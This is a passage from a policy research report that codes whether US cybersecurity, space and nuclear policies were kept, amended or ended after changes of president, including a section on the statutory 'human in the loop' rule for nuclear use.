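The scare prompted a proposal to write CISA's role into the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). The House Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments that reach the floor, did not select it, so the House never voted on it. CISA officials saw advantages in firmer legal footing but warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). Statutes can also expire, and the 2015 law that protects companies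 when they share threat information depends on a stopgap that ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

### Coding the cybersecurity policies

Critical infrastructure policy is rated "partly" on statute from 2009 because Congress had ordered the asset lists, and later created CISA, but did not order the rest of each directive. Shared threat is rated "yes" throughout because presidents of both parties have named foreign hackers or spies as a danger, though the evidence for the older policies is general statements. Industry opposition to the software rules is hard to judge because companies disliked particular requirements more than the aim. A "no" on industry opposition means little for classified policies, since companies could not oppose a text they had not seen.

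| Policy | Transition | Outcome | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's cyber initiative (NSPD-54) | 2009 | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical infrastructure (PDD-63) | 2001 | Replaced, 2003 | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same (HSPD-7) | 2009 | Replaced, 2013 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same (PPD-21) | 2017 | Kept | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
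| The same (PPD-21) | 2021 | Replaced, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same (NSM-22) | 2025 | Partly idled | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offensive operations (PPD-20) | 2017 | Replaced, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same (NSPM-13) | 2021 | Amended, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same (NSPM-13) | 2025 | Kept, as far as is public | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 2017 | Amended, 2017 and 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
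| The same | 2021 | Amended, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software attestations (Order 14028) | 2025 | Idled, 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Central checks on attestations (Order 14144) | 2025 | Ended, 2025 | No | No: not yet set up | Yes | Unclear |
| Rest of Order 14144 | 2025 | Amended, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Military and intelligence systems (NSD-42) | 1993 to 2021, five transitions | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | No |
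| The same (NSD-42 and NSM-8) | 2025 | Replaced, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber sanctions (Order 13694) | 2017 | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2021 | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Amended, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| White House cyber coordinator | 2017 | Ended, 2018 | No | No | Yes | No |
| National Cyber Director | 2021 | Kept | Yes | No: no staff yet | Yes | No |
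| The same | 2025 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | 2025 | Idled | No | No: part-time members | Yes | No |
| CVE catalogue | 2025 | Kept, after a near lapse | No | Partly: a CISA contract | Yes | No |

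## Which space policies lasted and which were cancelled?

A plan to send people to the Moon requires rockets, factories and test stands that can take more than a decade to build, whereas a cybersecurity directive mostly gives existing officials new duties. Presidents announce Moon plans, but Congress funds them a year at a time, and many of its members represent the places where the hardware is built.

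Other space policies lack such backing. The National Space Council, a White House coordinating body, is established by statute but has almost no budget. Satellite export controls cost the government little but cost manufacturers a good deal. These policies fared very differently after changes of president. Two projects from President Trump's first term did better under Biden than after Trump returned.

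### From Constellation to Artemis

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttle and return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. NASA called the programme Constellation. It included a capsule named Orion, a rocket to launch it, a larger cargo rocket and a lunar lander. Congress endorsed the goal in 2005 by directing NASA to set up a programme for a sustained human presence on the Moon.

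When Obama took office, NASA's Constellation programme was backed by a 2005 authorisation act. That act told NASA what to do but did not fund it. Congress provides the money through separate annual spending acts, and it had not provided enough. In October 2009 a panel appointed by Obama judged the human spaceflight programme "unsustainable" and estimated that it needed about $3 billion more a year. In February 2010 Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, on which NASA had spent about $9 billion, and paying private companies to carry astronauts to the space station.

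Members of Congress from both parties objected to cancelling Constellation, especially those from states that depended on the shuttle. The shuttle was about to retire, so their constituents stood to lose both their existing jobs and the new ones Constellation had promised. Two senators, the Democrat Bill Nelson of Florida and the Republican Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas, led the compromise that became the NASA Authorization Act of 2010. Congress accepted the cancellation but ordered NASA to keep building the capsule and to develop a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). It set the rocket's minimum lifting power and told NASA to use existing contracts, workers and parts where practicable. The rocket's first flights use main engines left over from the shuttle.

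The destination for NASA's astronauts changed between presidents, but work on the rocket and the capsule continued under Obama, Trump and Biden. Obama chose an asteroid, and NASA planned to have a robot fetch a boulder from one for astronauts to visit. Trump's administration dropped that mission in 2017. That December, Trump signed Space Policy Directive 1, which replaced the paragraph about the asteroid in Obama's space policy with a return to the Moon. NASA named the new programme Artemis in 2019.

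Biden's White House affirmed its support for Artemis within weeks of the 2021 inauguration, according to The Space Review, an online journal. The SLS rocket first flew in November 2022 and sent an uncrewed Orion capsule into orbit around the Moon, according to the Congressional Research Service. A crew of four flew around the Moon in 2026. The Moon landing, which the first Trump administration had scheduled for 2024, slipped to 2027.

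The most serious threat to the SLS rocket came from Trump, the president who had started Artemis. In 2025 he proposed retiring the SLS and Orion after three flights, cutting NASA's budget by 24.3% and spending $1 billion more on Mars. Senators responded by adding nearly $10 billion for human spaceflight to that July's budget act. The Space Review's *Space traffic coordination’s threat of derailment* describes the money as a lifeline for the SLS and for Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon. In December Trump made the Moon the priority again with an executive order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), which called for a landing by 2028 and the first parts of an outpost by 2030.

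CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?* explains that in February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV, no earlier than 2028. The agency also cancelled a more powerful upper stage for the SLS and paused Gateway. By October, NASA (2026) planned to send four astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test operations with the landers, though Wall (2026), in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, noted that it had not set a firm launch date. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA will not choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin until tests show which is better. Artemis has been amended more than once, but NASA is still preparing the astronauts, capsule and rocket for a Moon landing.

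### The Space Force

In 2017 the House voted for a separate military space service, but Air Force leaders opposed it and the Senate did not agree. Trump took up the idea in 2018. Congress created the Space Force in the defence act for fiscal 2020, which Trump signed on 20 December 2019. Democrats, who controlled the House, won paid parental leave for federal employees as part of the deal.

The Space Force was thirteen months old when Biden took office. His press secretary answered an early question about it with a joke, but the White House declared its full support the next day. Abolishing the service would have required an act of Congress. The Space Force's budget roughly doubled during Biden's term, from about $15 billion to about $29 billion, partly because the service took over satellite programmes from the other services.

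Trump has since proposed much faster growth for the Space Force. His plans for fiscal 2026 would raise its funding by nearly 40%, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2025), a federally funded research organisation. Much of the increase was for Golden Dome, his missile defence project, and came from the one-off budget act. For fiscal 2027, House appropriators backed $55.5 billion for the Space Force but only $397.9 million for Golden Dome, according to ISS Tracker's *House appropriators back $55.5 billion Space Force budget, omit reconciliation funds*. The administration wants another $17.5 billion for Golden Dome through a second one-off act. A later Congress could end the project by declining to pass another such act, while the Space Force would remain.

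The Space Force scores well on all four predictors of survival. It was created by statute, it has its own staff and budget, both parties recognise the threat it addresses (Chinese and Russian weapons that can attack satellites), and contractors welcome the spending. Its survival is therefore unsurprising, but we cannot tell from this case which of the four mattered.

### The National Space Council

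The National Space Council has been authorised by statute since 1988, but not every president has used it. The vice president chairs it, and its members are mostly the heads of departments with an interest in space. Under George H. W. Bush it played a major part in plans to send astronauts to the Moon and Mars, according to Scientific American, though it sometimes had little power over the agencies, particularly the military ones. Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all declined to use it and relied instead on the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

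Trump revived the National Space Council in June 2017, and SpaceNews counted eight meetings in his first term. Its future was unclear in early 2021, because Biden's memo on how his White House would make security policy did not mention it. Biden kept the council, and in December 2021 he signed Executive Order 14056, which set out its members and duties.

The Trump order that set the 2028 Moon goal also revoked Biden's order on the National Space Council. Scott Pace, who ran the council's staff in Trump's first term, said the new order left most space decisions from that term in place, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order to Ensure U.S. Space Superiority* on SpacePolicyOnline.com. The director of the White House science office now coordinates space policy. ISS Tracker's *OSTP taking on space policy coordination work in place of National Space Council* reported that in March 2026 an official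 from the office called it "the coordinator and integrator of space policy".

The National Space Council is inactive, as it was from 1993 to 2017, but the 1988 law authorising it is still in force, so a later president could revive it without asking Congress. The House spending bill for fiscal 2026 included money for it, according to the Space Foundation's *U.S. House Appropriations Committee Full Committee Markup*. Congress can create a council to advise the president, but it has little means of making a president take the council's advice. Few people outside the White House lose anything when the council stops meeting, because another office can coordinate space policy.

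### Satellite export controls

Export controls on satellites followed almost the opposite path to those on encryption. In 1996 Clinton moved control of the commercial communications satellites still on the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, as he did with civilian encryption. Manufacturers had asked for the change because Commerce gives more weight to trade.

In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. American companies helped investigate this and an earlier failure, and members of Congress came to suspect that the companies' advice had improved China's missiles. In October 1998, Congress put all satellites and related parts back on the Munitions List, effective March 1999. Presidents normally decide what belongs on that list, but Congress made this decision by law.

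The law survived the changes of president in 2001 and 2009. Neither George W. Bush nor Obama could return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department by executive order. Manufacturers opposed the law throughout, complaining that it covered even minor parts and drove away foreign customers. European companies began to sell satellites with no controlled American components, which buyers could launch on Chinese rockets without US permission.

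In 2009 Congress asked the administration to assess the risks of relaxing satellite export controls. The Defense and State Departments reported in 2012 that most communications satellites could safely move to the Commerce Department's control. The defence act that Obama signed in January 2013 gave the decision back to the president but kept a ban on exports to China, North Korea and countries that sponsor terrorism. Most commercial satellites moved to Commerce in 2014 and stayed there under Trump and Biden.

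The encryption and satellite controls had the same starting point, and industry made a similar argument about foreign rivals in both cases. The administration could relax the encryption controls by rule and did so within four years. The satellite controls were set by statute and took about fifteen years to undo. That probably explains much of the difference, though not all, because anyone could copy encryption software, while officials could stop a satellite shipment and had a specific event to fear in a launch in China.

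### Space traffic coordination

The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns satellite owners of possible collisions. In June 2018 Trump's Space Policy Directive 3 assigned the civilian part of that work to the Commerce Department so that the military could concentrate on defence. Commerce was to provide basic warnings free, and private companies could sell more advanced services. The resulting system is called the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS).

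Biden kept the directive, but the work started slowly. Congress had to be convinced that Commerce should run it, and the responsible office had no permanent head for 15 months after the transition, according to *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA’s TraCSS Space Traffic System*. Testing began by its 30 September 2024 deadline.

Trump's second administration then tried to cancel TraCSS, the space traffic system that his first had ordered. After layoffs at Commerce's space office, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget from about $65 million to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Officials argued that Biden's team had failed to finish TraCSS and that private firms had shown they could do the job, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program*. Breaking Defense's *Industry lobbies to protect Commerce space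 office at risk of cuts* (2025) reported that the Aerospace Industries Association and other groups asked Congress to keep the funding. Congress provided $52.5 million.

Trump's December 2025 order left the directive in force but removed the promise that basic services would be free of direct user fees. SpaceNews' *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS* reported that the next budget request, for $11 million, would have cut 16 posts and kept a copy of the trial version "for historical reference". In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted for $50 million instead and told the agency to continue work on TraCSS, according to SpaceNews' *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*.

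The trial of the Traffic Coordination System (TraCSS) grew from 35 users in April to more than 70 in August, but Jewett (2026), in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*, found that it was still officially a pilot. Commerce had planned to make it fully operational by January. An industry source told FedScoop, in *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*, that the system was essentially operational already and that nobody knew why the office would not call it that. Repeated attempts to cut the budget have delayed the system but have not ended it.

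### Did these policies survive only because of the money?

The Space Launch System (SLS), which critics nicknamed the "Senate Launch System", is the clearest case of contractors protecting a policy. Boeing builds the rocket's main stage in New Orleans, Northrop Grumman makes its boosters in Utah, and a NASA centre in Alabama manages it. Lockheed Martin builds the Orion capsule. Congress told NASA to reuse existing contracts, which kept much of the work with companies that already had it.

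Building parts years before each flight also makes cancellation look wasteful at any time. NASA slides published by the National Academies show a section of the Artemis IV fuel tank in October 2025, more than two years before the earliest landing date. A president can abandon a half-built rocket, so it is not a hard-to-reverse outcome in Lowande and Poznansky's sense, but abandoning it means admitting that the money already spent is lost.

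One fair objection is that the SLS survived because of spending, which doesn't show that the rocket was a good idea. NASA's inspector general put spending on Artemis at about $93 billion through fiscal 2025, and each launch of the SLS and Orion costs about $4 billion, according to Space Daily. The first landing is at least eight years later than Bush planned. NASA's current head, Jared Isaacman, seems to agree in part. In a speech published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), he promised to stop creating programmes "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and to resist "the lobby of suppliers". Yet he has kept the SLS and frozen its design so that it can fly more often.

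The objection is persuasive for the rocket and the capsule, and their survival doesn't show that they were the best way to reach the Moon. It explains less about the other cases. Obama ended Constellation even though it had many of the same contractors and $9 billion of work behind it. Gateway got new money from Congress in July 2025 but was on hold eight months later. The Space Review reported that NASA reassigned Gateway's power unit to a Mars mission, which may have softened opposition to the hold. TraCSS, whose budget is about 1% of the cost of one SLS launch, has survived two attempts to defund it, because satellite operators want its warnings.

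Spending seems to protect a policy mainly by creating people who would lose something if it were cancelled and who can complain to a member of Congress. A free service can do the same for less money. The National Space Council had no such supporters, but the satellite controls lasted for years even though the companies they affected opposed them. The goal of returning to the Moon also survives for a reason unrelated to contractors, which is that leaders of both parties want Americans to get there before China, which plans a landing by 2030.

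### Coding the space policies

Constellation counts as ended because NASA lost the Moon goal, its rockets and its lander, even though the capsule continued. The National Space Council counts as idle whenever the 1988 law was in force but the president was not using the council. It is rated "partly" on agency because it had a small White House staff. Fear of China is marked "yes" for the Moon programme only from 2021, because few leaders in 2009 presented the Moon as a race.

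| Policy | Transition | Outcome | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 2009 | Ended, 2010; capsule kept | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SLS and Orion | 2017 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Asteroid mission | 2017 | Ended, 2017 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Artemis | 2021 | Kept | Partly: rocket and capsule | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Amended, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
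| Gateway | 2025 | Idled, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Space Force | 2021 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| National Space Council | 1993 | Idled until 2017 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| The same | 2021 | Kept, under a new order | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Idled, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Satellites on the Munitions List | 2001 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
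| The same | 2009 | Replaced, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite controls at Commerce | 2017 to 2025, three transitions | Kept, with amendments | Partly: export bans only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Space traffic coordination | 2021 | Kept, with a slow start | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Amended, 2025; work slowed | No | Yes | Yes | No |

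## What changes when a new president reviews nuclear posture?

US nuclear submarines, missiles and bombers serve for decades, so a new president inherits weapons that his predecessors chose and replacements that will not be finished while he is in office. But he can quickly change the official account of what the weapons are for by issuing a nuclear posture review. The review describes the threats the administration sees, the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, and the weapons it wants to add or retire. Every new president from Clinton to Biden produced one.

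The Defense Department's policy office leads each review. It consults the military's Joint Staff, Strategic Command (the headquarters that would carry out a nuclear strike), the State Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that makes and maintains warheads. Congress ordered the reviews of 2001 and 2010 in defence acts it passed before George W. Bush and Obama were elected. The other three administrations chose to hold theirs.

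### What a review can decide

A president can rewrite declared policy alone, as presidents have also done with the policy on conventional arms sales abroad. A review can then shape the employment guidance, the president's classified instructions for nuclear war planning. Biden's 2022 review informed a 2024 update of that guidance, according to *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) by the Arms Control Association, which advocates arms reductions. The executive branch must send Congress a summary of any changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect, as Liang (2026) explains in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Congress does not have to approve the changes.

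A president depends on Congress to fund weapons, as with rockets. Every year from fiscal 2017, Congress also forbade the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the long-range missiles in underground silos. In December 2025 it made that minimum permanent law and added a minimum of 450 launch facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

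### Five reviews compared

The table covers the triad of delivery systems (submarines, ICBMs and bombers) and the assurances given to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that don't have nuclear weapons. The entries for 1994 and 2001 are less certain than the rest because Clinton's Pentagon released its results mainly as briefing slides and Bush's review stayed classified, though newspapers published leaked passages in 2002.

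| Review | Three delivery systems | Declared conditions for use | Assurance to non-nuclear states | New or retired weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, Clinton | Kept, with fewer submarines and bombers | No major change; first use still possible | None in the review; renewed in 1995 for NPT members, unless they attacked alongside a nuclear state | Nuclear role of surface ships ended; cruise missile for submarines kept in storage |
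| 2001, George W. Bush | Kept, within a wider "new triad" that added conventional strike, defences and weapons production | Leaked text included retaliation for chemical or biological attack, and targets that conventional weapons could not destroy | No new one; officials repeated the 1995 wording | Peacekeeper ICBM retired; earth-penetrating bomb studied |
| 2010, Obama | Kept, with one warhead on each ICBM | "Extreme circumstances"; the fundamental role is to deter nuclear attack | No use against NPT members that comply with their non-proliferation duties | Stored cruise missile retired |
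| 2018, Trump | Kept, with replacements for all three | "Extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks | Same as 2010, with a broader right to change it | W76-2 warhead and new cruise missile added; B83-1 bomb kept |
| 2022, Biden | Kept, with replacements for all three | "Extreme circumstances", with a goal of moving to "sole purpose" | Same promise as 2010 | New cruise missile cancelled; B83-1 retired; W76-2 kept |

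Declared nuclear policy has changed less than the campaign arguments about it. A "sole purpose" policy would mean that nuclear weapons exist only to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. Biden had supported the idea for years, but his review concluded that adopting it immediately would be too risky because rivals were building non-nuclear weapons that could do comparable damage. He kept it as a goal. Liang points out that the 2018 and 2022 reviews both left open the first use of nuclear weapons.

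### A strategy review without a posture review

Trump's second administration has not published a nuclear posture review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a Senate committee on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal one because the declared policy of Trump's first term was "very good". His answer in effect dropped Biden's sole-purpose goal. When the U.S. government described its published nuclear policy to other NPT members in 2026, it named two general documents, the National Defense Strategy and the National Security Strategy. The defence strategy gives few details about nuclear forces, though CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes a new emphasis on "escalation management", which the 2018 review did not explicitly mention.

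The Trump administration's nearest equivalent to a nuclear posture review is a "nuclear strategy review". Two days after his Senate testimony, Colby told a House committee that his office was working on a strategy for a few problems he could not discuss in public. *Trump's Nuclear Review* (Edelman, Creedon and colleagues, 2026), written by five former officials and advisers, calls it a closely held "mini review" that could still have significant effects. In August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed its results. They want more options for limited nuclear strikes in a regional war, and they said declared policy would not change.

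The larger shift may concern damage limitation, the requirement that US forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. NBC News reported that the review would give this requirement less weight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) argues that this could remove a reason for building a larger long-range force but make Washington more reliant on threats to start a limited nuclear war. A senior congressional staffer complained that the review contradicted Trump's stated aims. The review was still under way on 2 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

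### The cruise missile that Congress would not let go

In the mid-1980s the Navy put a nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile on surface ships and attack submarines. George H. W. Bush announced its withdrawal in 1991, and the Navy had brought the missiles ashore by mid-1992. It kept the option of returning them to submarines, which some observers saw as a reassurance to allies in Asia. The Obama administration called the missile redundant in its 2010 review, and the Navy finished retiring it in 2013.

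Trump's 2018 review proposed a new one, the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N). Biden's first budget included small sums for it, $5.2 million for the missile and $10 million to study a warhead. His 2022 review then proposed cancelling it, and he asked for no money in the next three budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) sets out how Congress responded:

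1. For fiscal 2023 Congress appropriated $25 million for the missile and $20 million for its warhead, none of which Biden had wanted.
2. For fiscal 2024 it appropriated $130 million and $70 million. The defence act for that year also ordered the Pentagon to set up a major acquisition programme and have the weapon ready for initial use by 30 September 2034.
3. In March 2024 the Pentagon's acquisition chief told the Navy to open a programme office, although the administration still opposed the missile.
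4. In July 2025, under Trump, Congress added $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for the warhead in a one-off budget act. The first awards for prototype designs followed in August.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 then required the Pentagon to deliver a first batch by 30 September 2032.

Biden's officials argued that the missiles would take space on submarines from conventional weapons and give crews extra training and maintenance work. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $10 billion over ten years, excluding later production. Supporters replied that bombers take time to arm and fly from the United States, that aircraft based near an enemy are exposed to attack, and that missiles on attack submarines would be near a crisis more often. General Mark Milley, Biden's top military officer, backed the missile.

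Even under a president who supports it, the SLCM-N has struggled to get into the regular budget. The administration relied on the one-off money for fiscal 2026 and left the missile out of its fiscal 2027 request. Senator Deb Fischer, a Republican, warned that this could put the 2032 deadline at risk (ExchangeMonitor, *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process*, 2026). The head of the NNSA said the missile would return in the fiscal 2028 budget (Salem, 2026). By then a Navy organisation also had a stake in the missile, which Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe listed among three critical programmes that his command supports (*FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, 2026).

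### The W76-2, kept by a critic

The 2018 review also proposed the W76-2, a weaker version of an existing submarine warhead. Its yield is less than 10 kilotons instead of about 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2022). The argument for it was that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war, expecting the United States to be unwilling to respond with a large one. Because the NNSA only had to modify a warhead it already made, the Pentagon could announce the deployment in 2020, two years after proposing it.

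During his 2020 campaign, Biden called the low-yield W76-2 warhead a bad idea and said having it would make the country more inclined to use it. He kept it anyway. His 2022 review called the proposed sea-launched nuclear cruise missile "no longer necessary" because the W76-2 was already helping to deter limited attacks. If the warhead had still been a proposal in January 2021, he could have dropped it by requesting no money for it, although Congress might have overruled him, as it did on the missile. But it was already at sea, and withdrawing it would have meant taking an option away from the military in full view of Russia.

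### The B83-1

The B83-1, a nuclear bomb from the 1980s, has a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, about 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Obama's administration planned to retire it once the modernised B61-12 bomb was proven. Trump's administration decided in its 2018 review to keep it until the military had a suitable replacement. Biden's administration reversed that decision in its 2022 review, citing rising maintenance costs and the bomb's growing limitations.

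Members of Congress worried about losing a weapon that could reach deeply buried bunkers, so in the defence act for fiscal 2023 they restricted the B83-1's retirement until the Pentagon had studied the problem. In October 2023 the Pentagon announced the B61-13, which has a much higher yield than the B61-12 but far less than the B83-1. Many analysts saw it as a concession to win congressional consent to the retirement. The NNSA completed the first B61-13 in May 2025, under Trump. Three presidents made three different decisions about the B83-1, but work on its partial successor continued when the presidency changed parties.

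### No nuclear explosions since 1992

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. Within days Congress passed a nine-month halt to testing. George H. W. Bush was reluctant but signed it because it was attached to a spending bill. Clinton extended the halt and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. Every president since has kept the moratorium, including George W. Bush and Trump, who opposed ratifying the treaty.

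The 1992 law no longer requires the US moratorium on nuclear testing. It banned tests after September 1996 unless another country conducted one, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. The moratorium has lasted as a practice that the weapons laboratories can accept. They maintain the warheads with computer simulations and subcritical experiments, which the American Institute of Physics describes as implosions that do not create a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

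On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He told reporters the next day that the United States had stopped testing many years ago and that resuming was appropriate, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Ernest Moniz, Obama's energy secretary, noted in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz* that the post could refer to Russia's recent tests of missiles and other delivery systems. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for explosive tests.

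On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plans involved "noncritical explosions" and no nuclear blasts, Fortune (2025) reported. One source told CNN that nobody at the NNSA had expected the order. Energy officials prepared to meet White House officials, hoping to persuade Trump to accept their approach, though he could overrule them.

The argument for testing has since grown stronger inside the government. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of hiding a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity to muffle the shock that seismic stations would detect. Schneider (2026) uses the charge to defend Trump's order in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, while Moniz had written that neither Russia nor China had tested since the 1990s. In March the State Department's arms control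 chief said the government was "still assessing", according to ExchangeMonitor's *State Department arms control head* (2026). The United States had also voted in 2025 against a dozen UN resolutions it used to support, on subjects including the test ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning* (2026).

The NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The moratorium on nuclear testing was still in place eleven months after the president's order, although he could end it without Congress repealing anything. A fully instrumented nuclear test would probably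 take two to three years to prepare, so an order given now might not produce one before January 2029.

### Do contracts protect weapons?

The large replacement programmes began under Obama and have continued through three changes of party. They include the B-21 bomber, a new air-launched cruise missile and the Sentinel ICBM. Air & Space Forces Magazine found that the 2018 review's plans for these weapons were largely the same as Biden's. The magazine also describes the programmes as on track, but in 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Sentinel's cost had risen by 81%, to about $141 billion, and that it would be at least three years late. Biden's administration certified Sentinel to continue, and Congress made the 400-missile floor permanent the following year.

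New presidents usually change declared nuclear policy but keep the weapons, with several exceptions. Obama retired the nuclear Tomahawk, and George W. Bush retired the Peacekeeper, a deployed ICBM. Neither weapon was still in production, and the Navy had long kept its Tomahawks in storage. Bush's earth-penetrating bomb never got past a study, and his administration dropped it in 2005 after Congress refused to fund it. These cases fit a narrower rule, that a weapon is least likely to be cut while companies are building it.

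In 2022 the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N) was only a study, the Navy called it "cost prohibitive", and President Biden wanted to cancel it. It survived because enough members of Congress wanted it. The W76-2, a low-yield warhead, was cheap and quick to produce, so it never had many contractors supporting it.

Presidents can also cut weapons quickly. George H. W. Bush announced the 1991 withdrawal in a single speech, without a posture review, and it removed far more types of weapon from service than any review has. Part of the stability since then must come from agreement among presidents, because none after him has tried to give up a leg of the triad. Contracts and the missile floor would matter more if a president tried to do so.

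Congress has also made it easier to start new weapons. The fiscal 2026 defence act created an NNSA programme to develop new or modified warheads in about five years instead of ten to fifteen. Even at that speed, a warhead started in 2026 would reach production under the next president.

### Human control of nuclear use

One sentence from the 2022 review became law. In it, Biden's officials wrote that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The Pentagon defines a weapon as having a human in the loop if a person must select and authorise its targets, and a human "on the loop" if a person can only step in to stop it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the idea to earlier steps, including a 2021 recommendation by the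 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and a joint paper with Britain and France in August 2022. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Congress put a version in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, four weeks before he left office. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* has two parts. The first is a sense of Congress, a formal opinion with no binding force. It supports using AI in early warning networks and in planning, and urges particular care that AI does not expose critical weapons to compromise. The second is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

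The Act is narrower than the review, in which Biden's officials promised human involvement both in informing the president and in carrying out the order. The Act covers only the second, although AI could influence a president most through the warnings and options that reach him before he decides. It also says "should", sets no penalty and assigns no office to check compliance. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the provision, says it ensures that final authorisation stays with humans. The text supports a weaker claim, that Congress has declared this to be US policy and a president cannot revoke the declaration alone.

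In May 2026 Trump's administration told other NPT members that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. That wording is closer to Biden's review than to the Act, although the same administration had already chosen the 2018 review over the rest of Biden's. The commitment requires no sacrifice and nobody in either party openly opposes it, so it was easy to keep in 2025. It would be harder to keep if the military wanted a warning or planning system that worked faster than people could check it.

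### Coding the nuclear policies

Contractors gain from most of these weapons, so industry opposition is "no" for all of them and doesn't help explain which ones survived. The Navy counts as the owner of the old Tomahawk even though it had little wish to keep it. A weapon counts as "partly" backed by statute if the law funds it but doesn't order it built.

| Policy | Transition | Outcome | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
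|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triad of delivery systems | 1993 to 2025, six transitions | Kept | Partly: missile floor from late 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Declared conditions for use | 2009 | Replaced, 2010 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2017 | Amended, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2021 | Amended, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
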